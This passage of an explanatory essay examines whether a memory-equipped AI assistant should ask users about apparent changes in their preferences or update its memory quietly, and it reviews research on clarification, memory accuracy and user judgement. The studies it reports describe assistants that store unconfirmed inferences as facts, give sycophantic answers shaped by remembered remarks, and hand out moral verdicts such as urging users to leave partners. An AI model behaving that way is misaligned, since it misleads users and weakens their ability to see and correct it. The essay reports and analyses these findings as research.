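| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (5 questions) | +1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) | −0.90 |
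| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) | −0.96 |

Even the gain of 1.36 is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives 4.05 against 3.79 for the same model and cost, a gain of only 0.26. The method also lost at the highest cost per question, where an assistant most needs to know when to stop asking. When the cost rose fivefold, GPT-4.1's average number of questions about the animal barely fell, from 11.8 to 11.5.

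The method does give a reasonable result without tuning. The researchers had to search for the best setting of each alternative, and that setting changed with the task and the penalty for asking. The flight test is the most encouraging and the closest to Maya's situation. The model saw a user's five previous choices and had to predict the next. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 did as well with an average of 1.5 well-chosen questions as it did by always asking four, and twice as well as it did with none. But each user's preferences stayed the same throughout, so the model never had to judge whether they had changed.

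All of this depends on the model's probabilities. GPT-4.1 and Gemini were reasonably well calibrated on animals (their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right) but less so on diagnoses. A model that is overconfident about Maya will underestimate how much it could learn by asking her.

### When the user can correct the assistant

In these tests, the conversation ended when the assistant acted. Maya can reply "No, keep my Sundays free", and the possibility of that reply makes acting first more attractive. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include such corrections in the calculation. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a short list of hypotheses about what the user wants and compares two values:

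$$V_{\text{act}} = R_{\text{now}} + \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{after correction}} - C_{\text{correction}}\right]$$

$$V_{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{act after answer}}\right] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}}$$

$R$ is the net reward from an action, $C$ is a cost to the user, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the replies the system simulates. If the user accepts the first action, the correction term is zero. REVOIR asks only if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is higher.

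Suppose the assistant tells Maya what it has done with the Sunday rule, and that correcting a mistake counts as a loss of 0.8 for her, the same as answering a question. If she corrects it at once, the mistake causes no other loss. The expected losses are then as follows.

| How often Maya corrects a mistake | Ask first | Keep the rule and tell her | Drop the rule and tell her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
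| Half the time | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| Never | 0.80 | 1.44 | 2.80 |

If the user always corrects mistakes, the assistant should follow the likelier explanation and let her object. She then has to step in only when the assistant is wrong, rather than answer a question every time. If she misses half of the mistakes, asking is best. It stops being best once she catches about three-quarters of them.

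Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. In one version the assistant's answer was final, and in the other a simulated user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell, whereas that total rose for every other method. REVOIR often calculated that asking first would be no better than answering and being corrected. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason was no substitute for this calculation. At higher reasoning settings it rarely asked for clarification, apparently because the extra reasoning went into composing an answer.

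In a second test, an agent prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59 percent of the preferences of users whose profiles it had as examples, and 56 percent for new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about six points, so asking more questions did not mean better service. Without the example profiles, REVOIR roughly matched that agent while asking about one-eleventh as many questions.

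The kitchen test didn't allow corrections, so it supports choosing questions carefully but isn't evidence for or against acting first. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, which can mislead. In Howard's bidding example, knowing the company's own costs was worth 1 on his scale, knowing the competitors' bid was worth 27, and knowing both was worth 29, more than the sum. A question with little value of its own may still be worth asking if it makes the next answer more useful.

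### Why a predicted answer is not a confirmation

Both methods have the assistant imagine the user's replies before it decides whether to ask. If it can imagine Maya's answer, asking her may seem unnecessary.

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to make such predictions for a different purpose, to improve its own drafts. It predicts what the user will say about a draft and revises it until it predicts a satisfied reply. This can catch mistakes already apparent from the conversation, such as ignoring a format the user asked for. On maths problems, accuracy was 79.6 percent with this method, compared with 74.1 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

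They warn against using the method for information that only the user has. Any prediction of it is a guess, and revising a response to fit that guess makes the assistant more confident but not more accurate. Even after training, predicted replies scored about 20 out of 100 in maths, 44 in coding and 36 in writing for overlap in wording with the actual replies. These scores understate the agreement, because two replies can mean the same thing in different words. But the actual replies came from a simulated user, and there's no reason to expect Maya to be easier to predict.

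The problem would remain even with a better predictor. A simulated answer comes from the assistant's existing beliefs about Maya, so it contains no new evidence about her. It can help the assistant estimate what a question is worth, but it can't replace her answer. Maya would most probably say that the rule no longer applies. If the assistant treated this prediction as her answer, it would drop the rule, with an expected loss of 2.80. If it accepted that it didn't know, it would keep the rule, with an expected loss of 1.44. Worse, if it recorded the prediction as something she had said, it would treat a 72 percent guess as a fact in later conversations.

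An assistant still should not ask whenever it can. When Zeng and colleagues added a training bonus that kept questions frequent, scores fell in all three domains. Without the bonus, the assistant almost stopped asking in maths and coding, where the request contained most of what it needed. In writing, where the request left out most of what the user wanted, about a third of its actions were still questions.

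### Users with unusual preferences

An assistant that knows little about a user has to rely on what most people want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, used a simple mathematical model to study how this affects everyone else. Each user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences, which mostly follow one of two opposite patterns. Any single preference departs from the user's pattern with probability $p$. The assistant knows how common each pattern is, but not which one a user follows. It asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest, getting $B$ of them wrong. The user's utility is

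$$U = n - k - B$$

Asking about a preference guarantees that the assistant gets it right, which earns a point, but the assistant also loses a point for asking. A question therefore raises the score only if the answer helps the assistant get other preferences right.

Take ten preferences about work and free time. Suppose 90 percent of users would generally give up free time for extra pay, 10 percent generally would not, and 5 percent of individual preferences go against the user's pattern. The average utilities are then:

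| Users | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Minority | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | 8.1 |

An assistant that maximises average utility asks no questions and gets nearly everything wrong for one user in ten. A single question would prevent most of those errors, but the majority would lose more in total from being asked than the minority would gain.

To give more weight to users who fare badly, Park and colleagues add a parameter for aversion to inequality. They tested it on 5,000 people's sushi rankings. The assistant had to identify each person's two favourites among ten kinds, with a penalty of 0.3 for each question. The best number of questions was 4 if only average utility mattered, 9 with strong aversion to inequality, and 10 with still stronger aversion, which left nothing to guess. In the theoretical model, however, where the penalty per question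 is larger, extreme aversion eventually brings the best number back down to zero. The calculation cannot determine how much weight to give the worst-served users, because that is an ethical choice.

If most of the assistant's users welcome Sunday shifts, it may start by assuming that Maya probably does too and conclude that it needn't ask. This default can be accurate on average but repeatedly wrong about the same people. The model also treats questions as equally burdensome for every user, but someone whom the assistant regularly misjudges may well prefer answering a question to correcting it again.

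### Guessed costs and lasting errors

Nobody measured the 10, the 2 or the 0.8 in Maya's example, but the decision to ask doesn't require precise figures. At 28 percent, with the other figures unchanged, asking is worthwhile if the harm from wrongly dropping the rule is anywhere from 3 to 300. The decision is more sensitive to the burden of the question, and if that doubles to 1.6, asking is no longer worthwhile.

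The published methods assume how much a question burdens the user. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first. In the factual test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize a message only if it exceeds a word limit, which in their main runs was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. A short question therefore carried no penalty, even at an inconvenient moment. Neither method counts less direct effects, such as a question changing how closely Maya checks the assistant's later work.

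Most of the evidence also comes from simulated users, whose preferences researchers set in advance. Maya, by contrast, may not decide about her Sundays until someone asks. Simulated users can also be too cooperative. Deng and colleagues found that if theirs revealed its goal in reply to vague questions, the model could collect rewards without learning to ask good ones, so they trained the model with a stricter simulator. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulator against human judges, who agreed with 72 of its 89 decisions on whether to accept or correct an answer. None of these tests establishes how often a busy person would notice a mistake and bother to report it.

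The calculation also leaves out any explanation the assistant hasn't considered. If Maya's family has moved its day together to Saturday, as in the earlier example, she will truthfully say that she no longer needs her Sundays free. The assistant then drops the rule, considers the matter settled, and offers her manager a Saturday. An open question, such as "How would you like me to handle weekend shifts now?", could have revealed the change to Saturday. But the assistant had assigned no probability to that answer, so it saw no value in asking.

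The tests score single tasks, which is their most serious limitation for an assistant with memory. A wrong entry in a user model can do more damage than a wrong guess about one flight, because it affects every later decision that relies on it. In the version where wrongly dropping the Sunday rule has a penalty of only 1, an answer used once is worth 0.28, and a quiet update is better. If the assistant will use the entry three times before anyone corrects it, the answer is worth 0.84, and asking becomes worthwhile. Calculations for a single task therefore undervalue questions about lasting preferences, since one answer can serve many later tasks.

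How long an error lasts depends on whether Maya can see it. If the assistant wrongly drops the rule, she sees an unwanted Sunday on her rota and corrects it, so the loss of 10 happens only once. If it wrongly keeps the rule, it turns down shifts she never hears about, and she has no reason to object. At 2 a month, that loss reaches 24 over a year. Keeping the rule, which had been the safer guess, then has an expected loss of 17.28, against 2.80 for dropping it. The value of asking her rises from 1.44 to 2.80.

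## What is lost when the assistant updates quietly?

If the assistant wrongly keeps Maya's Sunday rule and never mentions it, she can lose shifts for a year without knowing it. But an assistant that asked about every change to its user model would be unbearable, and most of the answers would change nothing. In the ChatGPT histories that Dash and colleagues studied, the system updated its memory about once every 11 messages, counting only conversations in which it saved something.

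### Where quiet updates work well

Quiet updates suit facts that are trivial or soon out of date. In an example from OpenAI, a user who once asked for dinner recommendations in Singapore is now back home in California and wants takeaway that is still open tonight. With a stale memory, ChatGPT notes that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and lists 24-hour places there, whereas with a current memory it suggests restaurants near the user's home. The user shouldn't have to report coming home, and asking about it would only delay the answer.

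OpenAI built its current memory system largely to fix this kind of error. The first version, from April 2024, wrote short notes during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something, and the notes became outdated. In 2025 the company added a background process that drew on past chats, and in June 2026 it launched a version that could replace the notes. OpenAI tested how well each version recalled facts, followed preferences and accounted for the passage of time. The success rates below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

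| Test | 2024 (notes only) | 2025 (notes and background process) | 2026 (new background process) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large gains, though ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. The tests are also easier than Maya's case, because the right answer follows from the user's own words or the date. A vegetarian should get vegetarian recipes, and a birthday party planned for Saturday is over by Sunday. Maya hasn't said anything that establishes what one Sunday shift means for the others.

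### What users don't see

Quiet updating can do more harm when a user model holds psychological information, such as the user's wishes, intentions, emotions or beliefs, than when it holds only trips and birthdays. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52 percent of the 2,050 memories they examined. One memory recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. The researchers also show ChatGPT saving a memory, unasked, from the message "I prefer work life balance". Maya's January remark could have entered her user model in the same way.

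ChatGPT had created 96 percent of these memories without being asked, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that the same was true of 95 percent of 7,051 updates. OpenAI's newer system may store a different mix of information, but it relies less on explicit requests, so users probably start an even smaller share of its updates.

Most of the memories were accurate, but the 84 percent grounding figure overstates their reliability. It is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's full history, which includes memories ChatGPT had already written. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the share fell to 47 percent. Matching words can also miss a reversed meaning, since every word of "will work Sundays" appears in "I will not work Sundays".

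In a stricter check, an AI judge looked for support for the memories in the user's history. It rated 77 percent of them as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. Users with any doubtful memories had nearly three on average, though some of those memories came from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see.

Even three doubtful memories can matter, because each can shape every later answer that draws on it, and users can't correct an inference they never see. A wrong memory can also produce evidence in its own favour. Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes that Maya is free on Sundays and tells her manager she can work two of them. She finds it hard to say no and works both. The assistant now has two more shifts that seem to confirm its conclusion, although its own offer produced them. This can happen even if its training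 never rewards it for changing what she wants.

An assistant that updates quietly can record a passing mood as a lasting trait. Of the psychological memories, 73 percent concerned desires and only 14 percent emotions, which Dash and colleagues take as a sign that ChatGPT favours durable information. But a particular desire may not last. One memory records a man's "strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life", which could be a settled ambition or the product of one bad evening. The assistant can also apply a lasting trait at the wrong moment. One companion user interviewed by Guo and colleagues described a role-play in which a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a remembered fear of thunder.

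Memory systems also lose the conditions attached to what they store. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100 percent of the time. When a stored proposal had limits on its scope, OpenJarvis preserved them only 4 to 11 percent of the time. Hermes kept outdated values after a revision in 27 to 47 percent of cases. If an assistant like these suggested that Maya work alternate Sundays and she changed the subject, it might later treat that schedule as a fact about her.

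### How memory can feed sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is usually prompted by something in the user's latest message, such as a stated opinion, so the user has a chance of noticing it. When it is prompted by memory instead, that clue is missing. Maya might ask, in neutral terms, whether refusing Sunday shifts will hurt her chances of promotion. If the assistant remembers how much she values her Sundays, it may reassure her that it won't, and she would have no way of knowing that the memory had biased the answer.

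*MemSyco-Bench* tests for this problem. It reports a preliminary experiment in which three models answered factual questions with and without a remembered user remark that pointed to a wrong answer. In the paper's illustration, the user recalls learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. With the remark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56 to 40 percent, and the share of its answers that matched the remark's error rose from 24 to 52 percent.

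The full benchmark places such remarks in long simulated conversations and leaves a memory system to store and retrieve them. Its five tasks check whether the assistant:

- keeps the user's beliefs and tastes out of factual answers;
- respects a preference's scope, so that a liking for concise writing doesn't strip a team report of required detail;
- follows evidence over preference, so that a favourite laptop doesn't outrank one with better specifications;
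- uses the current version of a preference that has changed;
- uses valid preferences to personalise its advice.

The designers tested seven memory systems with two models. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the two tasks most relevant to quiet updates.

| Measure | No memory | Whole conversation in view | Seven memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 74% | 62% | 56–63% |
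| Factual answers that followed the user's memory | 19% | 33% | 32–43% |
| Answers that used an outdated preference | not tested | 16% | 22–49% |

Every memory system made the factual answers worse. Accuracy also fell with the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 49 percent to between 26 and 36 percent. Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem, because with Qwen3-8B and three of the memory systems, about 61 percent of all errors occurred when the system had found the relevant memory but the model used it badly.

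Neither model is among today's strongest, and the designers wrote the memories to mislead, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a leading assistant misleads a real user. Comparing the answers with and without memory is more informative, because the questions were the same in both cases.

The designers also tried two remedies on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Telling it to use memory only when appropriate helped some set-ups when memory conflicted with evidence, but lowered scores for personalised advice by 13 to 21 points. Asking it "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points, apparently because it kept answers that memory had already shaped. An assistant that has quietly adopted a wrong belief about Maya therefore can't rely on rechecking its answers to catch the mistake.

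### Is a visible record enough?

Letting Maya look up and reverse a change may not be enough to justify making it quietly. To correct a mistake, she has to open the memory page, the page has to show the change, she has to recognise it as wrong, and her correction has to take effect. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, she would correct only 41 percent of mistakes. In the earlier calculation, asking remained the best option until she caught about three-quarters of them, and that assumed she corrected them at once, whereas a correction in August can't restore a Sunday she lost in July.

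Some people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) didn't know that there were tools for managing a chatbot's memory. Developers can make this worse by placing the tools deep in a settings menu. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators could set rules on how many clicks it takes to reach the tools. Neither paper measures how often people open a memory page unprompted, which is the figure most needed to defend visible records.

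ChatGPT's memory summary can be incomplete, so the page may also leave out the change. A list of sources sometimes appears below a response, but OpenAI warns that it may not show everything that shaped the answer. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, warns that agents can store more about users than users can see. Some of what a model infers about a user is never saved as a memory. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes stored memories, which users can often read and delete, from inferences that go beyond anything users have said.

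*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out that users see only a memory store's current contents, not what the system has discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. If Maya's page reads "Available some Sundays", she can't tell that it read "Keeps Sundays free" in May, even if the page is complete. A version history would help, and OpenAI lists one as a possible control for its older saved memories, depending on the user's plan.

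Mistakes are harder to recognise when the entry is an interpretation. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* observes that users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact that they stated, but that a wrong assumption is much harder to see. "Lives in Boston" is plainly true or false, whereas "Values career growth" is true of many people, so Maya would be unlikely to suspect that it is why her assistant keeps offering her shifts.

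Her correction may not go as far as she expects, either. If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less often but keeps the chat, file or email it came from. To remove a saved memory completely, she has to delete the memory, the chat where she first shared the information, and any other copies. Some users would rather manage the record themselves. One participant in the 2025 interviews thought that memory should be "user-edited", and another wanted timed deletion, which would suit moods and temporary plans. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user who had relied on the old list to configure ChatGPT called the move to a summary "really disruptive". These are individual complaints, though from people who had noticed their records and wanted to use them.

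### Showing decisions as well as conclusions

A more useful record would include what the assistant decided and why. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) tested such a record with 16 people exploring a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. The assistant, SpotMe, watched the screen, listened to users thinking aloud, and decided every 15 seconds whether to help, offer help or stay silent. A log showed its interventions and some of its decisions to stay silent, with the evidence and reasons for each.

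Before seeing the log, three participants had thought SpotMe's silence was a delay or that it was waiting for a question. Afterwards, they understood that the silence was deliberate. All 16 participants agreed that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how the system worked. Maya's situation in June is similarly ambiguous, because the assistant accepts her shift and says nothing about her other Sundays. A log entry such as "Treated as a one-off; Sunday rule unchanged" would clear this up.

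The log also made some people more comfortable with a quieter assistant. One participant switched from direct help to being asked first, partly because the log would still show what SpotMe had considered. But participants who understood a decision didn't always agree with it, and five objected to a decision or to part of its justification. Five also couldn't see how SpotMe had inferred what they needed from their clicks and words, and one asked, "How would it know I'm confused?"

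Reading the log didn't change SpotMe's later behaviour; participants had to use separate settings to do that. One wanted to tell it "Don't stay silent next time" from within the log. Another objected when an earlier comment seemed to influence a later decision, because they hadn't meant their reaction to one moment as a standing instruction. Maya could reasonably want either. The researchers introduced everyone to the log and set aside 15 to 20 minutes for it, so we can't know from this experiment how many people would have opened it on their own.

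To get around that problem, *FORGETMENOT* proposes a brief notice when the system stores something. The notice would give the category of information, its purpose, how long the system expects to keep it, and the risks. Maya would then learn of a change to her Sunday rule while she still remembered the June shift clearly, without having to answer a question. However, the notices would have to be rare, because she would soon stop reading them if one appeared every 11 messages.

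### Storing only what the user has confirmed

An assistant could also store only the preferences that the user has confirmed. *EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a privacy system for smart glasses that works this way. The system decides whether to mask each region of a video frame, such as a computer screen or a shipping label, and asks the wearer when its scores for masking the region and keeping it visible are close. It stores only decisions that the wearer has explicitly confirmed or corrected, and uses them to guide later ones. When a new decision conflicts with an old one, the system keeps the old record but stops using it.

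Wang and Zhang tested the system on recordings by 10 people, who had marked what they wanted hidden. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for regions to mask and regions to keep. On a fixed set of clips, it rose from 57 percent with no memory of the wearer's preferences to 96 percent with their full history. Confirmed information can support good personalisation, at least for a narrow decision that recurs many times a day. Questions about Maya's values would come up far less often, so a memory built this way would fill slowly.

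The 96 percent figure applies only if the wearer has confirmed every earlier preference, which nobody would do in practice. The researchers therefore also let EgoVeil ask about only 5 percent of its decisions. Without asking, it would have got 40 percent of those decisions wrong, compared with 16 percent of decisions picked at random. The answers also improved its later decisions more than answers to the same number of randomly chosen questions did. A system can therefore ask only about doubtful cases and still learn from the replies.

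Confirming a preference doesn't settle its scope, however. Some EgoVeil users accepted showing a routine desktop but wanted emails or private conversations masked, a distinction that "hide my screen" doesn't capture. To handle this, EgoVeil uses a language model to judge whether a new decision conflicts with an old one or belongs to a different context. Suppose Maya confirms "Keep my Sundays free" in January and "Accept this Sunday shift" in June. If the model labels the pair a conflict, the system will quietly deactivate the January preference, even though she had confirmed it. To avoid this, the system would need to ask her how the two statements relate, as well as asking about each one.

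The experiment also doesn't show that people would tolerate the questions. Wang and Zhang used the wearers' earlier annotations to simulate their replies, so every request for feedback received an answer and no one's patience was tested.

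## What can go wrong when the assistant raises the mismatch?

Asking Maya about her Sundays would prevent many of the errors that quiet updates cause, but it takes her time and attention and can make her feel profiled or judged. It can also push her towards one answer, or leave her so confident in the assistant that she stops checking its work.

The earlier calculation counted only Maya's time and attention, as a loss of 0.8. Answering a simple question may take little effort. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 90 people answered an assistant's multiple-choice questions before it made recommendations, and only 17 percent agreed that answering took extra effort. But they were paid participants with nothing else to do, so their ratings don't measure the burden of being interrupted. Maya may see the question between two meetings, or at the end of a day when she has no patience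 left.

### Questions that make people check less

That experiment, published in November 2026, mainly tested how questions affect what people do with the answer that follows. Each of the 180 participants worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds for cycling, finding a flat in Chicago or arranging a dinner for friends. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a strict requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. For example, a smart lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves.

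Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their choices. The researchers had prepared all the recommendations in advance, and two of the three each person saw broke one of the requirements. For example, a lock might suit someone who wanted to install it themselves but take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find every fault by comparing them with the recommendation.

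| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faults that participants pointed out | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
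| Need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Part of this is a real benefit, since recommendations that followed people's preferences gave them less to change. Requests for changes on grounds of taste fell from 19 to 11 percent. But the questions raised acceptance of faulty recommendations by 13 points and of correct ones by 15, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. If these rates held elsewhere, asking would have to prevent a quarter of the assistant's faults just to keep people from accepting more faulty recommendations than before.

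Participants who answered questions accepted 60 percent of recommendations when the fault was in a part that a question had covered, and 43 percent when it was in the part that no question had covered. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, or that people may look less critically at a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the parts covered by questions always matched the participant's preference, while the other part matched it only by chance. It is also unclear whether people overlooked more faults or noticed them and accepted the recommendation anyway. Those who had answered questions reported noticing fewer faults (40 percent against 50), but that difference could be due to chance.

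The experiment's questions concerned preferences about a task, such as who installs a lock, and nobody had to live with the result. Maya will have to work the shift, so she may check more carefully. But an assistant that asks about her family may seem to understand her better than one that asks about a lock. Suppose she has told it that she must be home by six. It asks whether the Sunday shift is a one-off, she says yes, and it accepts a shift that ends at eight. The question about Sundays didn't prevent this mistake, and if the experiment's finding applies here, it made her less likely to notice it.

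General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who monitored only trust would miss the change in how people checked the assistant's work. A developer who monitored satisfaction would see an improvement.

### Feeling profiled or judged

When the assistant says "You usually keep Sundays for your family", Maya learns that it has kept a remark from January and is comparing her behaviour with it. She may be glad of the reminder, or she may find it disrespectful, as the companion user found the reminder about cold drinks.

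There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, but some on how the fear of judgement affects what people say. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's reasons for wanting AI help with the emails for which they actually preferred it. Participants often mentioned quality and personalisation, but neither predicted their choices. The researchers suggest that people gave reasons that sounded acceptable, since wanting to avoid mental effort seems less professional than needing help with something urgent. People's poor memory of their own motives could also explain part of the gap.

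If they are right, an assistant that makes a user uncomfortable loses information as well as goodwill. Suppose Maya wants the shift because family Sundays have become exhausting. She may not want to tell that to a machine that keeps notes, and "it's just this once" is an easier reply. The assistant would then take her word for it and record a one-time exception, even though her priorities had changed.

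### How a question can change the answer

So far, Maya has had a definite view of her Sundays, whether or not she shared it. Many psychologists doubt that people always have one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises research in which people form a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already had. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none gave its position as a reason.

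Maya's love for her family is presumably more stable than a taste in stockings, but her preference between this shift and this Sunday may not be. If she forms that preference while reading the assistant's message, the message helps shape it.

Asking can also affect what people do later, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. In one study, 26 percent of students who had answered a question about whether they intended to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14 percent of those who had not. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for behaviour that is socially approved or easy to carry out.

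Later evidence is weaker. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials with more than 104,000 participants and found an effect of only 0.06. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that trials with positive results were more likely to be published. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effect was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with an average of 0.09 in the other 37. Trials with a low risk of bias on a broader checklist still showed an effect of 0.07, so there may be a small effect. But Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title as Wood and colleagues' review, had already concluded that the case for using such questions in public health was limited.

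There is also no agreed explanation for why a question would change behaviour. It might bring an existing attitude to mind, or make people uncomfortable about the gap between what they believe they should do and what they have done. Wood and colleagues found little support for either explanation. The evidence suggests that one neutral question is unlikely to change Maya's later behaviour much. If it does, it probably favours the answer that sounds more admirable, which for many people would be time with family.

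### When people accept the wrong account of themselves

A false statement about someone's views can have a larger immediate effect than a question. In *choice blindness* experiments, researchers secretly alter a person's answer and ask them to explain it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in a Swedish park a survey of moral opinions. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to support it. The experimenter read the altered position back as a question, such as "so you do agree that...?"

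Participants accepted just over half of the reversed answers, and 69 percent of them accepted at least one. Many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had written minutes earlier. They corrected the reversal more often when their original answer had been extreme, but still missed 31 percent of those reversals. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at catching reversals than anyone else.

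Wu found even lower detection when people had less at stake. Fifty paid participants compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. Four times, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to report 91 percent of these swaps. However, they had only just read the responses and had little reason to care about them.

It is less certain that such feedback changes what people later want. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered Swedish voters' answers to a political survey so that the answers seemed to favour the opposing coalition. Voting intentions then moved towards that coalition by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points for people whose answers the researchers left alone. The correlation between the manipulation and the shift was 0.35.

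Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried to repeat this before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants again missed more than half of the altered answers, but none of the 56 in-person participants switched candidates. In an online version with more than 3,000 people, 5 percent changed their voting intention after false feedback and 3.9 percent did so without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The online version moved answers only slightly past the midpoint, and the election was bitterly polarised, so these results may not contradict the earlier study. Still, the finding that people often miss false feedback has replicated much better than the finding that it changes their minds.

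An assistant can give false feedback without any trickery if its user model contains a wrong entry and it states that entry as fact. Suppose it asks Maya, "So your Sundays are still for your family?" If she still holds the value, she says yes. If she doesn't, suppose she goes along with the summary half the time, roughly the rate in the moral survey. Her "yes" then raises the probability that she still holds the value from 28 percent to only 44. Half is probably too high for something she knows as well as her own weekends. But an assistant that recorded her "yes" as confirmation would still be overconfident, and it would have gotten a better answer by letting her describe her Sundays.

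### Distorted value judgements in real conversations

These experiments lasted minutes and involved deliberate deception. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for distorted value judgements in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They define a value judgement as distorted if it is inauthentic, meaning it doesn't reflect the values the person actually holds. In Anthropic's example, someone deciding whether to leave a job talks to Claude and then puts titles and pay ahead of the creative fulfilment they really care about.

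A transcript seldom reveals what a person's real values are. The researchers therefore measured *potential* for distortion, based on how far the user handed moral judgement to the assistant:

- **None:** the assistant helps users to clarify their own values and doesn't impose a judgement.
- **Mild:** users occasionally ask for its opinion but keep the final say.
- **Moderate:** users regularly treat it as the arbiter of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person".
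- **Severe:** users systematically rely on its moral judgement instead of their own.

A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" counts as a match for "severe".

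Anthropic reports mild potential for value distortion in about 1 in 70 conversations, moderate in 1 in 210 and severe in 1 in 2,100. Maya's question falls under relationships and lifestyle, where around 8 percent of conversations had moderate or severe potential for distortion of values, beliefs or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for value distortion, users usually asked for a verdict ("am I wrong?") and Claude gave one. It called partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told people to leave them. Users rarely pushed back. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, so a user's approval is poor evidence that the assistant hasn't distorted their judgement.

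Sharma and colleagues found no case in the main sample where a user's value judgement had demonstrably been distorted. They could have detected one only if the user had come to regret the judgement and said so in the same conversation, so this is weak evidence that the harm is rare. The study also covers only one assistant and doesn't follow users across conversations, where a slow change in their values would show.

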